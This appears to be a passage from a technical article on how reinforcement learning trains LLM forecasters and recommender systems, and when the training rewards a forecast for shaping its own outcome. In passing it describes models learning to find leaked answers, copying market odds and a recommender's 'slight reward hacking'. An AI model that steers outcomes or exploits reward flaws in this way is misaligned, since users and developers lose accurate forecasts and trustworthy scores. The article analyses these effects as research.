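The step to the last line is valid only if c, the list of correct and incorrect answers, stays the same whichever answer the model samples. Suppose an office sends each case to department A or department B, and the choice counts as correct if that department accepts the case. A accepts 80% of the cases it receives and B accepts 50%. The second line still holds with these acceptance rates in place of c_a, but they add up to 130%, so they cannot describe one fixed correct answer. The update settles at a probability of 65% for A, which is neither department's acceptance rate. If the correct department were fixed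 in advance, and were A in 80% of cases, the update would settle at 80%.

Feedback can be limited to the chosen answer even when that answer has no effect on the outcome. Antunes and colleagues work on routing legal documents, where sending a document to one unit reveals whether that unit was right but not which other unit would have been. They recommend reinforcement learning for such cases. The identity still holds because the routing choice doesn't change which unit is right. When the correct answer is on record, they train directly on the score, which has the same optimum and no sampling noise.

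### Models that also choose their evidence

Two systems from 2026 let the model do its own research before it forecasts. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. The archive excluded everything published after the forecast date. The training set covered 1,028 Polymarket events, each forecast on several dates before it resolved, for a total of 3,965 tasks. The forecasts for an event were all scored against its one recorded outcome. GRPO compared 16 rollouts per task, without dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards.

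Many of these events had more than two outcomes, so their Brier score is the negative sum of the squared errors over all the options and runs from −2 to 0. On 230 later events, training raised the score from −0.731 to −0.626. Giving every option equal probability scores −0.771. The model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. A version trained on only one date per event reached −0.668.

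Ye and colleagues then measured how much of the gain came from finding evidence and how much from using it. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 higher than the untrained one. Articles the trained model found raised the scores of all four models that read them by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with up to ten steps of live web research per forecast. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², or one minus the Brier score, and a rollout that gave no forecast earned 0.55. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so the model could always earn more by answering than by giving no forecast. After training, it answered nearly all of the test questions, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185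 to 0.128.

On the 265 test questions, the trained model averaged −0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at −0.256. Answering 50% every time would have scored −0.25. The questions were chosen to be hard, with market probabilities between 10% and 90%, but market prices still scored −0.189. The trained model's better calibration is a real gain, but its lead over larger models is weak evidence of forecasting skill because none of the models beat a constant guess.

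These models choose what they read, and reinforcement can improve their choices. Their searches can change the forecast but not the event. To prove that their reward favours accurate forecasts, Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of questions, news and outcomes does not depend on the model being trained. This assumption holds automatically for past questions.

### Leaked answers

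A model can also score well because it has already been exposed to the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, in which the prompt or search results contain information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, in which the model's original training data included the outcome. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), both problems affected early studies that found language models forecast nearly as well as the best humans.

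Leakage and influence both bring forecasts and outcomes closer together, but with leakage the outcome changes the forecast rather than the reverse. If a search result reveals that the concert sold out, the best forecast is 100%, and the accuracy term pulls the model there while the influence term remains zero. A policy gradient can make leakage worse in a model that searches, because it reinforces any query that tends to turn up the answer. The model then learns to find reports of the event, which could look like foresight in a test.

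Some leaks come from how questions are selected. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve early only if it happens, so a dataset of questions that had resolved by June would contain too many that resolved "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to flag news that should not have been available on the forecast date. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, filtered pages by date and had a second language model check each remaining result. Unresolved questions avoid this kind of leakage because nobody has yet published the answer, but they are also the only questions whose outcomes a forecast can influence.

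### Drift towards 0% and 100%

The influence term drove forecasts to certainty in the bank-run example, and training on resolved questions can do so for unrelated reasons. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of forecasts after standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. The share was 7.9% when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, after reasoning that the chance was "almost zero".

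Bereket and Leskovec isolated the cause with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of "yes". They drew the answers in advance and used the logarithmic score as the reward. Under standard GRPO, the forecasts went to 1% in every category with a chance below one half and to 99% in every category above it. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They found the same pattern when they trained a language model to predict the results of recorded gene-editing experiments, where the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

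The concert numbers show how this happens. When the concert sells out, the rewards of the four forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.063. When it does not, the standard deviation is 0.095, because the score changes faster with the forecast. Dividing by these numbers gives each sell-out about 1.5 times the weight of each failure to sell out. With a true chance of 60%, the update behaves as if the chance were

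(0.6 × 1.5) / (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4) = 69%

Ye and colleagues prove a general version for large groups: the update aims at a distorted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome. For a yes-or-no event with true chance q and forecasts clustered tightly around m, this works out as

target odds = q/(1 − q) × m/(1 − m)

where the odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If q is above one half, the first factor is above 1 and the target is always higher than the current forecast. At m = 60% the target is 69%, and once the forecast reaches 69% the target is 77%. The forecast chases it towards 100%. If q is below one half, the forecast falls towards 0% in the same way. The formula holds for any smooth, strictly proper score, so replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic one would not help. With more than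 two outcomes the distortion can also flatten the forecast. In Ye and colleagues' own comparison it made the model overconfident and lowered its scores, with no significant change in how often its top choice was right.

An earlier method discards more of the score. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models each write two forecasts for the same question, and ranked each pair by closeness to the recorded outcome. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the higher-ranked text in each pair. The ranking records which forecast was closer but not by how much. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 90% ranks above a forecast of 60% three times out of five, although its expected Brier score is worse (−0.33 rather than −0.24).

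The method still improved accuracy. After training on 9,427 pairs, one model's score on 2,300 test questions rose from −0.221 to −0.200, and the other's rose from −0.212 to −0.197. Control models trained on random rankings scored −0.214 and −0.212, respectively. For the second model, the share of forecasts scoring better than −0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share scoring worse than −0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. More confident forecasts would produce both increases, and here the gains outweighed the losses on average.

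Training repeatedly on the same questions can also make forecasts too extreme. The best possible forecast for a single resolved question is its recorded answer, 0 or 1, and the model learns to say 60% only from a mix of similar questions with different answers. With repetition, it can memorize each answer, which is why Turtel and colleagues made only one pass through the data. Lee and colleagues likewise warn that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggest stopping early.

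The expected score on fresh questions helps distinguish this drift from influence. Live REINFORCE raised the concert forecast because a higher forecast raised the expected score. But if the chance stays at 60% whatever the forecast, drifting from 60% to 100% lowers the expected score from −0.24 to −0.4. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene-editing experiment, the reward on held-out questions began to fall early in the standard GRPO run.

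## FutureWorld: live training in which all sampled forecasts share one outcome

In live training, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, and the developer waits for the outcomes before updating it. Unlike in training on resolved questions, the forecasts could in principle affect the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that runs this process on a daily cycle.

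### A day in FutureWorld

A program collects upcoming events from 72 public websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model then removes questions that nobody could settle from public evidence, that don't matter, or that would be unsafe to release. On average, about 2,047 questions a day remain, and the program keeps 500 of them, balancing subject areas and avoiding near-duplicates.

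At 20:00 the forecasting model receives these questions, which should all resolve the next day. It makes four rollouts per question. In each, it must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the environment stores the whole rollout. At 20:30 the next evening, the environment looks up the outcomes. Over five observed days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no usable outcome by then, often because the website had not published it yet. Training discards these questions, which could bias the data if "yes" answers tend to appear sooner than "no" answers.

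For each remaining rollout, the environment fills in the negative Brier score as the reward, or −1 if the rollout gave no valid probability. GRPO then compares the four rollouts on each question and updates the model. The update skips the text of the search results, because the model did not write it. At the observed rate of missing outcomes, about 320 questions and 1,290 rollouts contribute to each day's training.

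Han and colleagues trained three open models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight consecutive days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all nine versions of each, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Over the eight days, accuracy generally rose, the Brier score improved and the calibration error fell gradually. The paper charts these gains but doesn't state their sizes. The final versions did better than the originals in most subject areas. They also did better on a separate five-day test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

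Some of the improvement may come from copying market odds. The models' searches could reach Polymarket and similar sites, and Han and colleagues acknowledge this access as a substantial potential advantage. A model that learned to look up the odds and repeat them would improve on all three measures.

### Why live training has no influence term here

This cycle doesn't publish forecasts. The model sends out search queries, and the system stores its probabilities until the next evening. That alone makes the influence term zero, so the average update is the same as it would be on resolved questions.

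A developer could easily add a publishing step. A published forecast can't change the temperature in Dallas, but it could affect the outcomes of some of FutureWorld's other test questions. Traders could respond to a forecast of hog prices in China, and Google's executives could read a forecast of the words they will use on an earnings call. How training compares the rollouts would then determine whether the policy gradient includes the full influence term, as it did for the concert website.

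### Comparing rollouts that share an outcome

Suppose the concert website adopts FutureWorld's method. Each week its model makes K rollouts with forecasts x₁, …, x_K. The website publishes their average, x̄, and the concert sells out with chance f(x̄). Each week has only one concert, so training scores all K rollouts against the same outcome. The derivation below is our own and uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so each rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.

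If four rollouts forecast 50%, 55%, 65% and 70%, the website publishes 60%. A forecast of x scores 2x − 1 more if the concert sells out than if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Gain in score from a sell-out | Gain in advantage from a sell-out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 55% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 65% | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +0.2 |

On average, a sell-out raises the score by 0.2. In the single-forecast case, multiplying this gain by the slope of 0.3 gave the influence term of 0.06. Subtracting the group average removes the gain the rollouts share. A sell-out now helps the two higher forecasts as much as it hurts the two lower ones, so making a sell-out more likely brings the group no net gain.

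For the general case, write A_k(1) for rollout k's advantage if the concert sells out and A_k(0) for its advantage if it does not. Given the K forecasts, the rollout's expected advantage is

f(x̄)A_k(1) + (1 − f(x̄))A_k(0)

As before, let training shift the centre m of the forecast distribution without changing its shape. The average update from rollout k is then the average derivative of this expression with respect to x_k. The forecast x_k affects the two advantages directly, and it affects f(x̄) because it makes up 1/K of the published average. The influence part, which comes through f(x̄), is

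(f'(x̄)/K) × (A_k(1) − A_k(0))

The K advantages sum to zero under either outcome, so the differences A_k(1) − A_k(0) also sum to zero across the group. Because the rollouts are exchangeable (they come from the same distribution, and swapping any two would change nothing), their influence parts all have the same average. These averages sum to zero, so each is zero.

The remaining part of the derivative is

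(1 − 1/K) × 2(f(x̄) − x_k)

If f is a straight line, this averages (1 − 1/K) × 2(f(m) − m), which is the accuracy term multiplied by 1 − 1/K. It is zero at the fixed point, so the concert forecast settles at 60%, as it does under regression, even though the website publishes its forecasts and readers respond to them. If f is curved, the influence part still averages to zero, but the forecast settles where m equals the average of f(x̄), which can differ slightly from a fixed point.

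The group average changes the gradient here because it depends on the sampled forecast x_k, which affects every other rollout's score through the outcome they share. Leaving a rollout's own score out of the average does not remove this dependence. Bereket and Leskovec classify this leave-one-out baseline as unbiased, which is correct for their questions because the forecasts cannot affect the answers. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average preserves the expected gradient, but their proof also assumes that the chance of each outcome is fixed.

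### A constant baseline and separate outcomes

Suppose the website instead subtracts a constant, such as the average score from earlier weeks. Rollout k then keeps its whole gain from a sell-out, and the influence part of its update averages

(f'/K)(2m − 1)

With four rollouts at 60%, the influence term is 0.3/4 × 0.2 = 0.015, a quarter of its usual size, because each forecast makes up only a quarter of the published number and gets only that share of the credit for moving the outcome. The forecast settles at 61.2%, where the chance of a sell-out is 60.4%. With one rollout per question, K = 1 and the influence term has its full size.

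The choice of training algorithm can therefore have an effect that tests on resolved questions would not detect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common alternative to GRPO, subtracts from the reward a learned prediction that depends on the prompt but not on the sampled forecast. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, PPO and GRPO without the division were almost equally well calibrated. But PPO would keep 1/K of the influence term on a published forecast with a shared outcome, while GRPO would keep none.

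Now suppose a band plays in four similar cities on the same night. The model makes one rollout for each city from the same prompt, and the website shows readers in each city only that city's forecast. Readers respond as before, with a slope of 0.3, but each rollout has its own outcome. A higher forecast in one city makes a sell-out more likely there and doesn't affect the other three scores. If training subtracts a constant, the influence term at 60% is the full 0.06.

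Subtracting the group average no longer removes the influence term, because the other three scores don't depend on the forecast and so act as an ordinary baseline. As on resolved questions, the whole update is a quarter smaller. The influence term therefore falls from 0.06 to 0.045, but the forecast settles at the same value.

| Outcomes | What training subtracts | Influence at a 60% forecast | Forecast settles at | Chance of a sell-out |
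|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared by four rollouts | Group average | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| One shared by four rollouts | A constant | 0.015 | 61.2% | 60.4% |
| One for each rollout | Group average | 0.045 | 67.5% | 62.25% |
| One for each rollout | A constant | 0.06 | 67.5% | 62.25% |

Separate outcomes could arise without anyone planning an experiment. A chatbot might tell thousands of students how likely they are to finish a course, in response to nearly identical prompts. Each student would see one forecast and have one outcome. If a developer grouped these conversations and compared the forecasts' scores, forecasts that encouraged students to finish, or to drop out, could earn more reward than others in the group.

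### The same cancellation in other work

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that covers this case. When a sampled response affects both its own reward and the rewards of the other responses in its group, the gradient of the group's average reward counts both effects in full. Training with a constant baseline counts only the effect on the response's own reward. GRPO counts that effect and subtracts 1/(K − 1) times the total effect on the others.

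In the shared concert example, a rollout's influence is 0.015 on its own score and 0.045 in total on the other three, which adds up to the full influence term of 0.06. A constant baseline leaves 0.015, and GRPO gives 0.015 − 0.045/3 = 0.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory by training a 9-billion-parameter model with rewards for varied answers. In one experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward penalized a response for matching the others in its group, so that the best policy would reproduce the country's actual spread of opinion. With two responses per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. The error after training was 0.13 with a constant baseline and 0.08 with Team-GRPO, their corrected method. The experiments did not involve forecasts, but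 they show that the way training counts a response's effects on other responses can change what a large language model learns.

GRPO's omission was harmful in that experiment because the model needed to account for the other responses, but the omission is useful for a forecaster whose readers want an accurate probability. Correcting it with Team-GRPO would restore the full influence term and move the concert forecast to 67.5%, because Team-GRPO counts a response's whole effect on the group. Team-GRPO's usual baseline recalculates the group's reward as if one response were missing. The website could not do this for a concert that took place only once, but it could use a baseline from other questions.

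Hudson proposed nearly the same arithmetic as a deliberate safeguard. In the zero-sum contest Hudson describes, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others on the same outcome. For K predictors, this is GRPO's advantage multiplied by K/(K − 1). If a prediction makes the outcome easier to predict, the other predictors' scores rise too, which cancels the gain. In one version, a model competed against a copy of itself that made identical predictions but was treated as fixed when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients were nearly identical to those from training with the predictions' influence on the outcome removed.

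Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules for predictions that guide a decision, only zero-sum rules can guarantee honesty about the best action. He infers that zero-sum incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. Group-relative training on a shared outcome may be an exception, because developers adopted the group average to reduce noise rather than to make rewards zero-sum.

### Drift that looks like influence

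Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The divided advantages still sum to zero under either outcome, so the influence part cancels as before. But the division still causes forecasts to drift towards 0% or 100%, as it does on resolved questions.

The concert forecast would end at 100%, with a 72% chance of a sell-out. The division would have raised the forecast, and sell-outs would have become more frequent because readers responded to it. Readers who saw more confident forecasts and more frequent sell-outs could easily conclude that training had rewarded the model for its influence. A developer could test which explanation is right by removing the division, after which a forecast on a shared outcome should return to 60%.

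Han and colleagues cite the standard form of GRPO, which includes the division, but their models' calibration improved. Eight days of training may have been too few for the drift to outweigh what the models were learning.

### The condition and its assumptions

The four cities and the shared concert are opposite extremes. In between, fans in one city might also see the forecasts for the others. Let a be the rate at which a forecast changes the chance of its own outcome, and b the rate at which it changes the chance of each other rollout's outcome. At a common forecast m, the influence part of the group-relative update is then

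(1 − 1/K)(a − b)(2m − 1)

Group-relative training therefore rewards influence only to the extent that a forecast moves its own outcome (a) more than those of the rollouts it is compared with (b). If every rollout shares one outcome, a and b are equal and the term disappears. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, two-thirds of the term remains.

The result depends on the rollouts having interchangeable roles. Suppose the website published the highest of its four forecasts for the shared concert. Only the rollout whose score would benefit most from a sell-out would then move the outcome, so the influence parts would no longer cancel. With the earlier standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this would add an upward push of about 0.008 per rollout. Comparing forecasts from two different models could cause a similar problem, because a model that usually gave higher forecasts would score better relative to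 the other whenever a sell-out became more likely.

The cancellation also applies only to the centre of the forecast distribution. A rollout that forecasts 70% makes a sell-out slightly more likely and outscores the others if one happens. A rollout that forecasts 50% has the same advantage if seats stay unsold. Training therefore favours both extremes slightly more than it would if nobody read the forecasts. In the concert example with four rollouts, this makes the spread narrow about 15% more slowly, but the forecast still settles at 60%.

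The derivation also assumes that readers respond only to the number they see this week. If they learned how the model tends to forecast and adjusted to that too, their response would depend directly on the model's parameters, and comparing one week's rollouts would not measure that dependence.

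## YouTube's REINFORCE recommender: learning from logged outputs and the responses they caused

Recommender systems were learning from the outcome of each output years before anyone trained forecasting models this way. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Google ran at YouTube. Unlike a probability forecast, a recommendation can't be accurate or inaccurate, so its reward has no accuracy term, and training can raise the reward only by finding videos that get a better response. But the order of events is the same as for a published forecast: the model samples an output, a person sees it and responds, and training rewards the output according to that response. At YouTube, the outputs and responses came from a stored log, and older models had produced many of the outputs.

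### Correcting for an older recommender

Given a user's history, the model assigned a probability to each of millions of videos. A separate ranking model then ordered its suggestions alongside those of other recommenders. A video that the user saw but did not click received a reward of zero. Otherwise, the reward depended on what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video also got credit for later viewing.

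REINFORCE assumes that the current model sampled the outputs it learns from. If an older system recommended a video ten times as often as the current model would, that video appears in ten times too many updates. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each update by an importance weight:

w(x) = π(x)/β(x)

Here π(x) is the current model's probability of recommending video x to this user, and β(x) is the probability that the older system would have done so. They couldn't record β, partly because they did not control all the recommenders, so they trained a second output layer to estimate it from the log. The exact weight for a sequence of recommendations is a product of many ratios π(x)/β(x) and can become very large, so they kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at e³, or about 20.

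They tested the correction in a simulation with ten videos worth 1 to 10 points, where the log contained the worst video most often and the best one least often. Without the correction, training converges to choosing each video with probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the log. The best video gets 4.5%, while the two in the middle get 13.6% each. With the correction, the model learned to choose the best video.

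YouTube displays many videos at once, so a model that puts all its probability on one video wastes the rest of the page. If the system draws K times from the model and removes duplicates, video x appears with probability

1 − (1 − π(x))^K

The top-K correction uses this probability in place of π(x), which multiplies the update by K(1 − π(x))^(K−1). With K = 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1%. At 30%, the video is almost certain to appear already, and the multiplier is only 0.08. Training then barely raises that video's probability any further, so other videos can still be recommended. Chen and colleagues derived the correction by assuming that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that the other videos do not affect its reward.

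They then tested the changes on live traffic, one after another.

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | not given |
| Off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The exploratory data came from 5% of users, who received recommendations sampled from the model rather than its top choices. The test compared a model trained partly on data from these users with one trained on the same amount of data but no sampled recommendations. In the other two tests, a small group of users received the new model. The gains cannot be added together, because each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test.

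The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the set of videos the old system favoured. Users also viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. But total watching time barely changed, so users may have been giving up on videos sooner. The evidence for the top-K correction is stronger, since later going back to K = 1 reduced watching time by 0.66%. Raising the cap on the weights from e³ to e⁵ reduced watching time by 0.52%.

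### Why reweighting keeps the influence

Polymarket questions and YouTube logs both supply past outcomes. The Polymarket outcomes would have been the same whatever the model sampled in training, but each recommendation in the YouTube logs helped cause the response logged with it.

For a single recommendation, the average update from the log is

Σ β(x) × [π(x)/β(x)] × R(x)∇log π(x) = Σ π(x)R(x)∇log π(x)

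where R(x) is the average reward among users who saw x. The older system's probabilities cancel, but R(x) remains, and it includes whatever effect seeing x had on those users. The right-hand side is the same REINFORCE gradient that the current model would get from live users. This requires that people still respond as they did when the log was made, and that the older system sometimes recommended every video the current model might choose.

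To apply this to forecasts, suppose the concert website tells each visitor how likely they are to buy a ticket. Visitors respond as the concert-goers did before, with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point at 60%. In the website's log, a random half of the visitors saw 50% and the other half saw 70%.

| Forecast | Visitors who bought after seeing it | Average score on those visitors | Average score on all visitors |
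|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| 70% | 63% | −0.238 | −0.250 |

Regression fits one probability to all the purchases and gets 60%, without using the record of who saw which forecast. REINFORCE with importance weights scores each forecast on the visitors who saw it. The 70% forecast scores 0.012 higher, so a model choosing between the two learns to output 70% every time. The two forecasts tie when scored on all visitors, so the 70% forecast's whole advantage comes from its influence on purchases.

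The influence term therefore depends on pairing each forecast with the response of the person who saw it. If training instead sampled new forecasts and scored them against the old purchases, the term would vanish, as it does with resolved questions.

The share of logged visitors who saw each forecast does not affect the average update. Suppose only 10% of visitors had seen 70%, and the current model chooses each forecast half the time. Each record of a 70% forecast then gets a weight of 5 and each record of a 50% forecast a weight of 0.56. The two forecasts then count equally in total, but the update is noisier. Reweighting can't find the performative optimum of 67.5%, because no visitor in the log saw that number.

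The random split matters because if the website had shown 70% mainly to keen fans, training would have credited the forecast with tickets the fans would have bought anyway. Chen and colleagues estimated β separately for each user's history, which solves this problem only if the history captures whatever the older recommenders were responding to.

### Imitating the log

Next-item prediction is a common supervised method that trains a model to predict which item comes next in the log. For the concert website, the model would learn to reproduce the old forecasts, giving 50% and 70% equally often, rather than to predict how visitors responded, as regression does. If the log contains every forecast, however well it scored, this copying does not reward influence.

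*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) compared three ways of training a recommender on a public music dataset with five billion interactions. A recommended track scored 1 point if the listener liked it, plus up to 0.1 for the fraction played. The first model was trained to predict the next recommended track, the second was trained only on tracks that listeners had liked or played to the end, and the third was trained using REINFORCE with importance weights. All three had the same architecture, data and computing time.

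| Training method | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Next-item prediction | 0.605 |
| Liked or fully played tracks only | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without importance weights | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with importance weights | 0.631 |

The logged sessions averaged 0.586. The estimates combine reweighted rewards from the log with the predictions of a model of listeners, and no real listener tried the new recommendations. Reweighting alone gave the best model an estimate of 1.47, which is implausibly high, so the small differences in the table are only suggestive. The ranking is still as expected, with methods that use the listeners' responses doing better than copying the log.

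### Fine-tuning on the best outputs

Training only on the tracks that listeners liked is a crude policy gradient. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, made this connection for language models. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question and gave an answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. Let R(x) be 1 if the developer keeps output x and 0 otherwise. The REINFORCE gradient is then

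E[R(x)∇log π(x)] = P(kept) × average of ∇log π(x) over the kept outputs

Fine-tuning moves the model along the average on the right, so the two methods step in the same direction.

This is exact only for the first step. After that, the model has changed while the kept outputs still come from its earlier version, as in YouTube's log without importance weights. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fine-tuning on selected outputs still maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u = π(x)/β(x):

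Σ β(x)uR(x) ≥ Σ β(x)R(x)[1 + log π(x) − log β(x)]

The left-hand side is the current model's expected reward. On the right, only log π(x) depends on the model, and maximising that part is the same as fine-tuning on the kept outputs. Adding importance weights tightens the bound.

A developer could therefore reward forecasts for influencing their outcomes even if the training code uses only supervised learning. If people saw the forecasts before the outcomes occurred, and the developer keeps only the best-scoring forecasts as training data, that selection rewards any influence that improved the scores.

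It can also remove the pressure to be accurate. Suppose the website keeps every forecast that scores above −0.2. A forecast above about 55% then passes if the visitor buys a ticket and fails otherwise, however extreme it is. The expected reward in that range is f(p), whose slope of 0.3 comes entirely from the forecast's influence on the visitor. A forecast of 60% passes 60% of the time, and one of 100% passes 72% of the time. Repeated rounds of sampling and selection would push a model that starts in this range towards 100%, whereas REINFORCE on the Brier score would stop at 67.5%. If visitors ignored the forecasts, every forecast above 55% would pass equally often.

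Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of selection on real forecasts in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning, of which 13,253 met their criteria, mainly a better Brier score than the crowd of human forecasters. They also dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, to limit overconfidence. To save money, they fine-tuned the model on only the 6,000 or so most recent qualifying pieces. The finished system scored −0.179 on test questions, against −0.149 for the crowd. The selection could not reward forecasts for influencing outcomes, because all the training questions had already resolved. Applying the same procedure to forecasts that a website had shown to its visitors would reward that influence.

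### Actual responses and predicted ones

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose two main feeds have 400 million daily users, has tried two kinds of reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version of its recommender, whose reward came from a learned predictor of how users respond. The model generated 512 videos for each user in a random 1% sample, and the predictor rated every video. Each video had its own rating, so subtracting the group's average did not cancel anything, unlike with FutureWorld's shared outcomes. The model was also fine-tuned on real viewing sessions after the half with the shortest playing times was discarded, so users' actual responses affected training by determining which sessions were kept.

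A predicted reward reflects a forecast's influence only if the predictor has learned that influence. Suppose the concert website trains a predictor of ticket purchases that isn't given the forecast each visitor saw. It predicts 60% for everyone, so the best forecast is 60%. If the predictor takes the forecast as an input, it learns 57% for visitors shown one forecast and 63% for those shown the other. A straight line through those points recovers the response function, and training against it leads to a forecast of 67.5%, even though no visitor ever saw that number. OneRec's predictor takes the video as an input, so its predicted reward can include the effect of showing that video.

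The reward also includes the predictor's mistakes. In one test, the reward was the predicted chance that a user would view a video. The team compared training on the current model's outputs with training on an earlier, fixed model's outputs. Using the current model's outputs raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributed the difference to slight reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

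The second version, in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), could learn from actual responses because OneRec was by then serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic. For each video a user had seen, the developers compared its playing time with the user's playing times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter received +1, videos the user marked as disliked received −1, and the rest received 0. Apart from the penalty for dislikes, this is the same as keeping the best outputs and fine-tuning on them.

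The developers had recorded OneRec's probabilities, so they could use importance weights for its recommendations. They had no probabilities for the older system and in effect gave its recommendations a weight of 1. Live tests on the main app compared training with and without OneRec's own recommendations, using about the same amount of data. The changes are relative to the first version of OneRec.

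| Measure | Older system's recommendations only | OneRec's own included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

Including the model's own recommendations improved all four measures, although the gain in watching time fell from 1.054% to 0.648%. The test can't show how much of the benefit came from learning from the model's own outputs and how much came from having correct weights for them.

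In a further test, training on actual playing time raised time spent in the main app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the learned predictor. Comments rose by 15.5% with the predictor but only 0.9% with the other reward, because the predictor combined several goals while the other reward depended mainly on playing time. For the wider launch, Kuaishou used only users' actual responses, partly to keep the system simple. *OneSearch-V2* (2026) describes a search system that also replaced its separate reward model with direct feedback from users' behaviour.

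Training a forecaster on actual outcomes would capture effects that nobody thought to model. If visitors who saw a high probability told their friends and then bought tickets together, the forecast would immediately get credit for those visitors' purchases. A learned predictor would miss the effect until the developer retrained it on a log that included it.

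## Performative gradient descent: estimating how the data respond to the model

REINFORCE rewards a forecast's influence without measuring how people respond. Performative gradient descent (PerfGD) measures that response and explicitly adds the influence term to the gradient. Izzo and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for models that a developer deploys to a whole population, such as a bank's credit model or a spam filter. Earlier methods retrained the model on each new batch of data, which at best leads to a stable point. Izzo and colleagues present PerfGD as the first algorithm that provably converges to the performative optimum.

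### One update, step by step

Suppose the concert website announces 55% every week for many weeks and then 60% every week for many weeks, instead of sampling its forecasts. PerfGD turns the results into an update as follows.

1. Deploy the current model and collect outcomes. With 60% announced, 60% of the concerts sell out.
2. Fit the parameters of the outcomes' distribution. A yes-or-no event has only one, its chance, which is 0.60 here.
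3. Compare with earlier deployments. At a forecast of 55%, 58.5% of the concerts sold out, so 5 more points of forecast brought 1.5 more points of chance. The slope is 0.3.
4. Use the slope to compute the influence term.
5. Add the ordinary regression gradient and take a step.

The fourth step applies the log-derivative identity to the outcome, as any forecaster that doesn't sample its forecasts would have to. For a yes-or-no event, the result is the measured slope times what a sell-out adds to the score:

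f'(p)[S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)] = 0.3 × (−0.16 + 0.36) = 0.06

The accuracy term is zero at 60%, so the whole update is 0.06. REINFORCE gives the same update on average. Further updates move the forecast to 67.5%.

REINFORCE differentiates the log-probability of the forecast, which the developer can compute because the model produced it, whereas PerfGD differentiates the log-probability of the outcome, which depends on the readers. Unlike REINFORCE, PerfGD therefore requires knowing the form of the outcome's distribution and how fast that distribution shifts. But PerfGD can estimate the influence of a model that gives everyone the same forecast, where REINFORCE would have no variation to learn from.

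The assumption that the distribution's form is known is a strong one for outcomes such as incomes or email features. Izzo and colleagues mostly use mixtures of normal distributions whose centres move with the model, because these can approximate any smooth distribution. A single yes-or-no event always has a known form, the Bernoulli distribution, so only the slope is hard to find.

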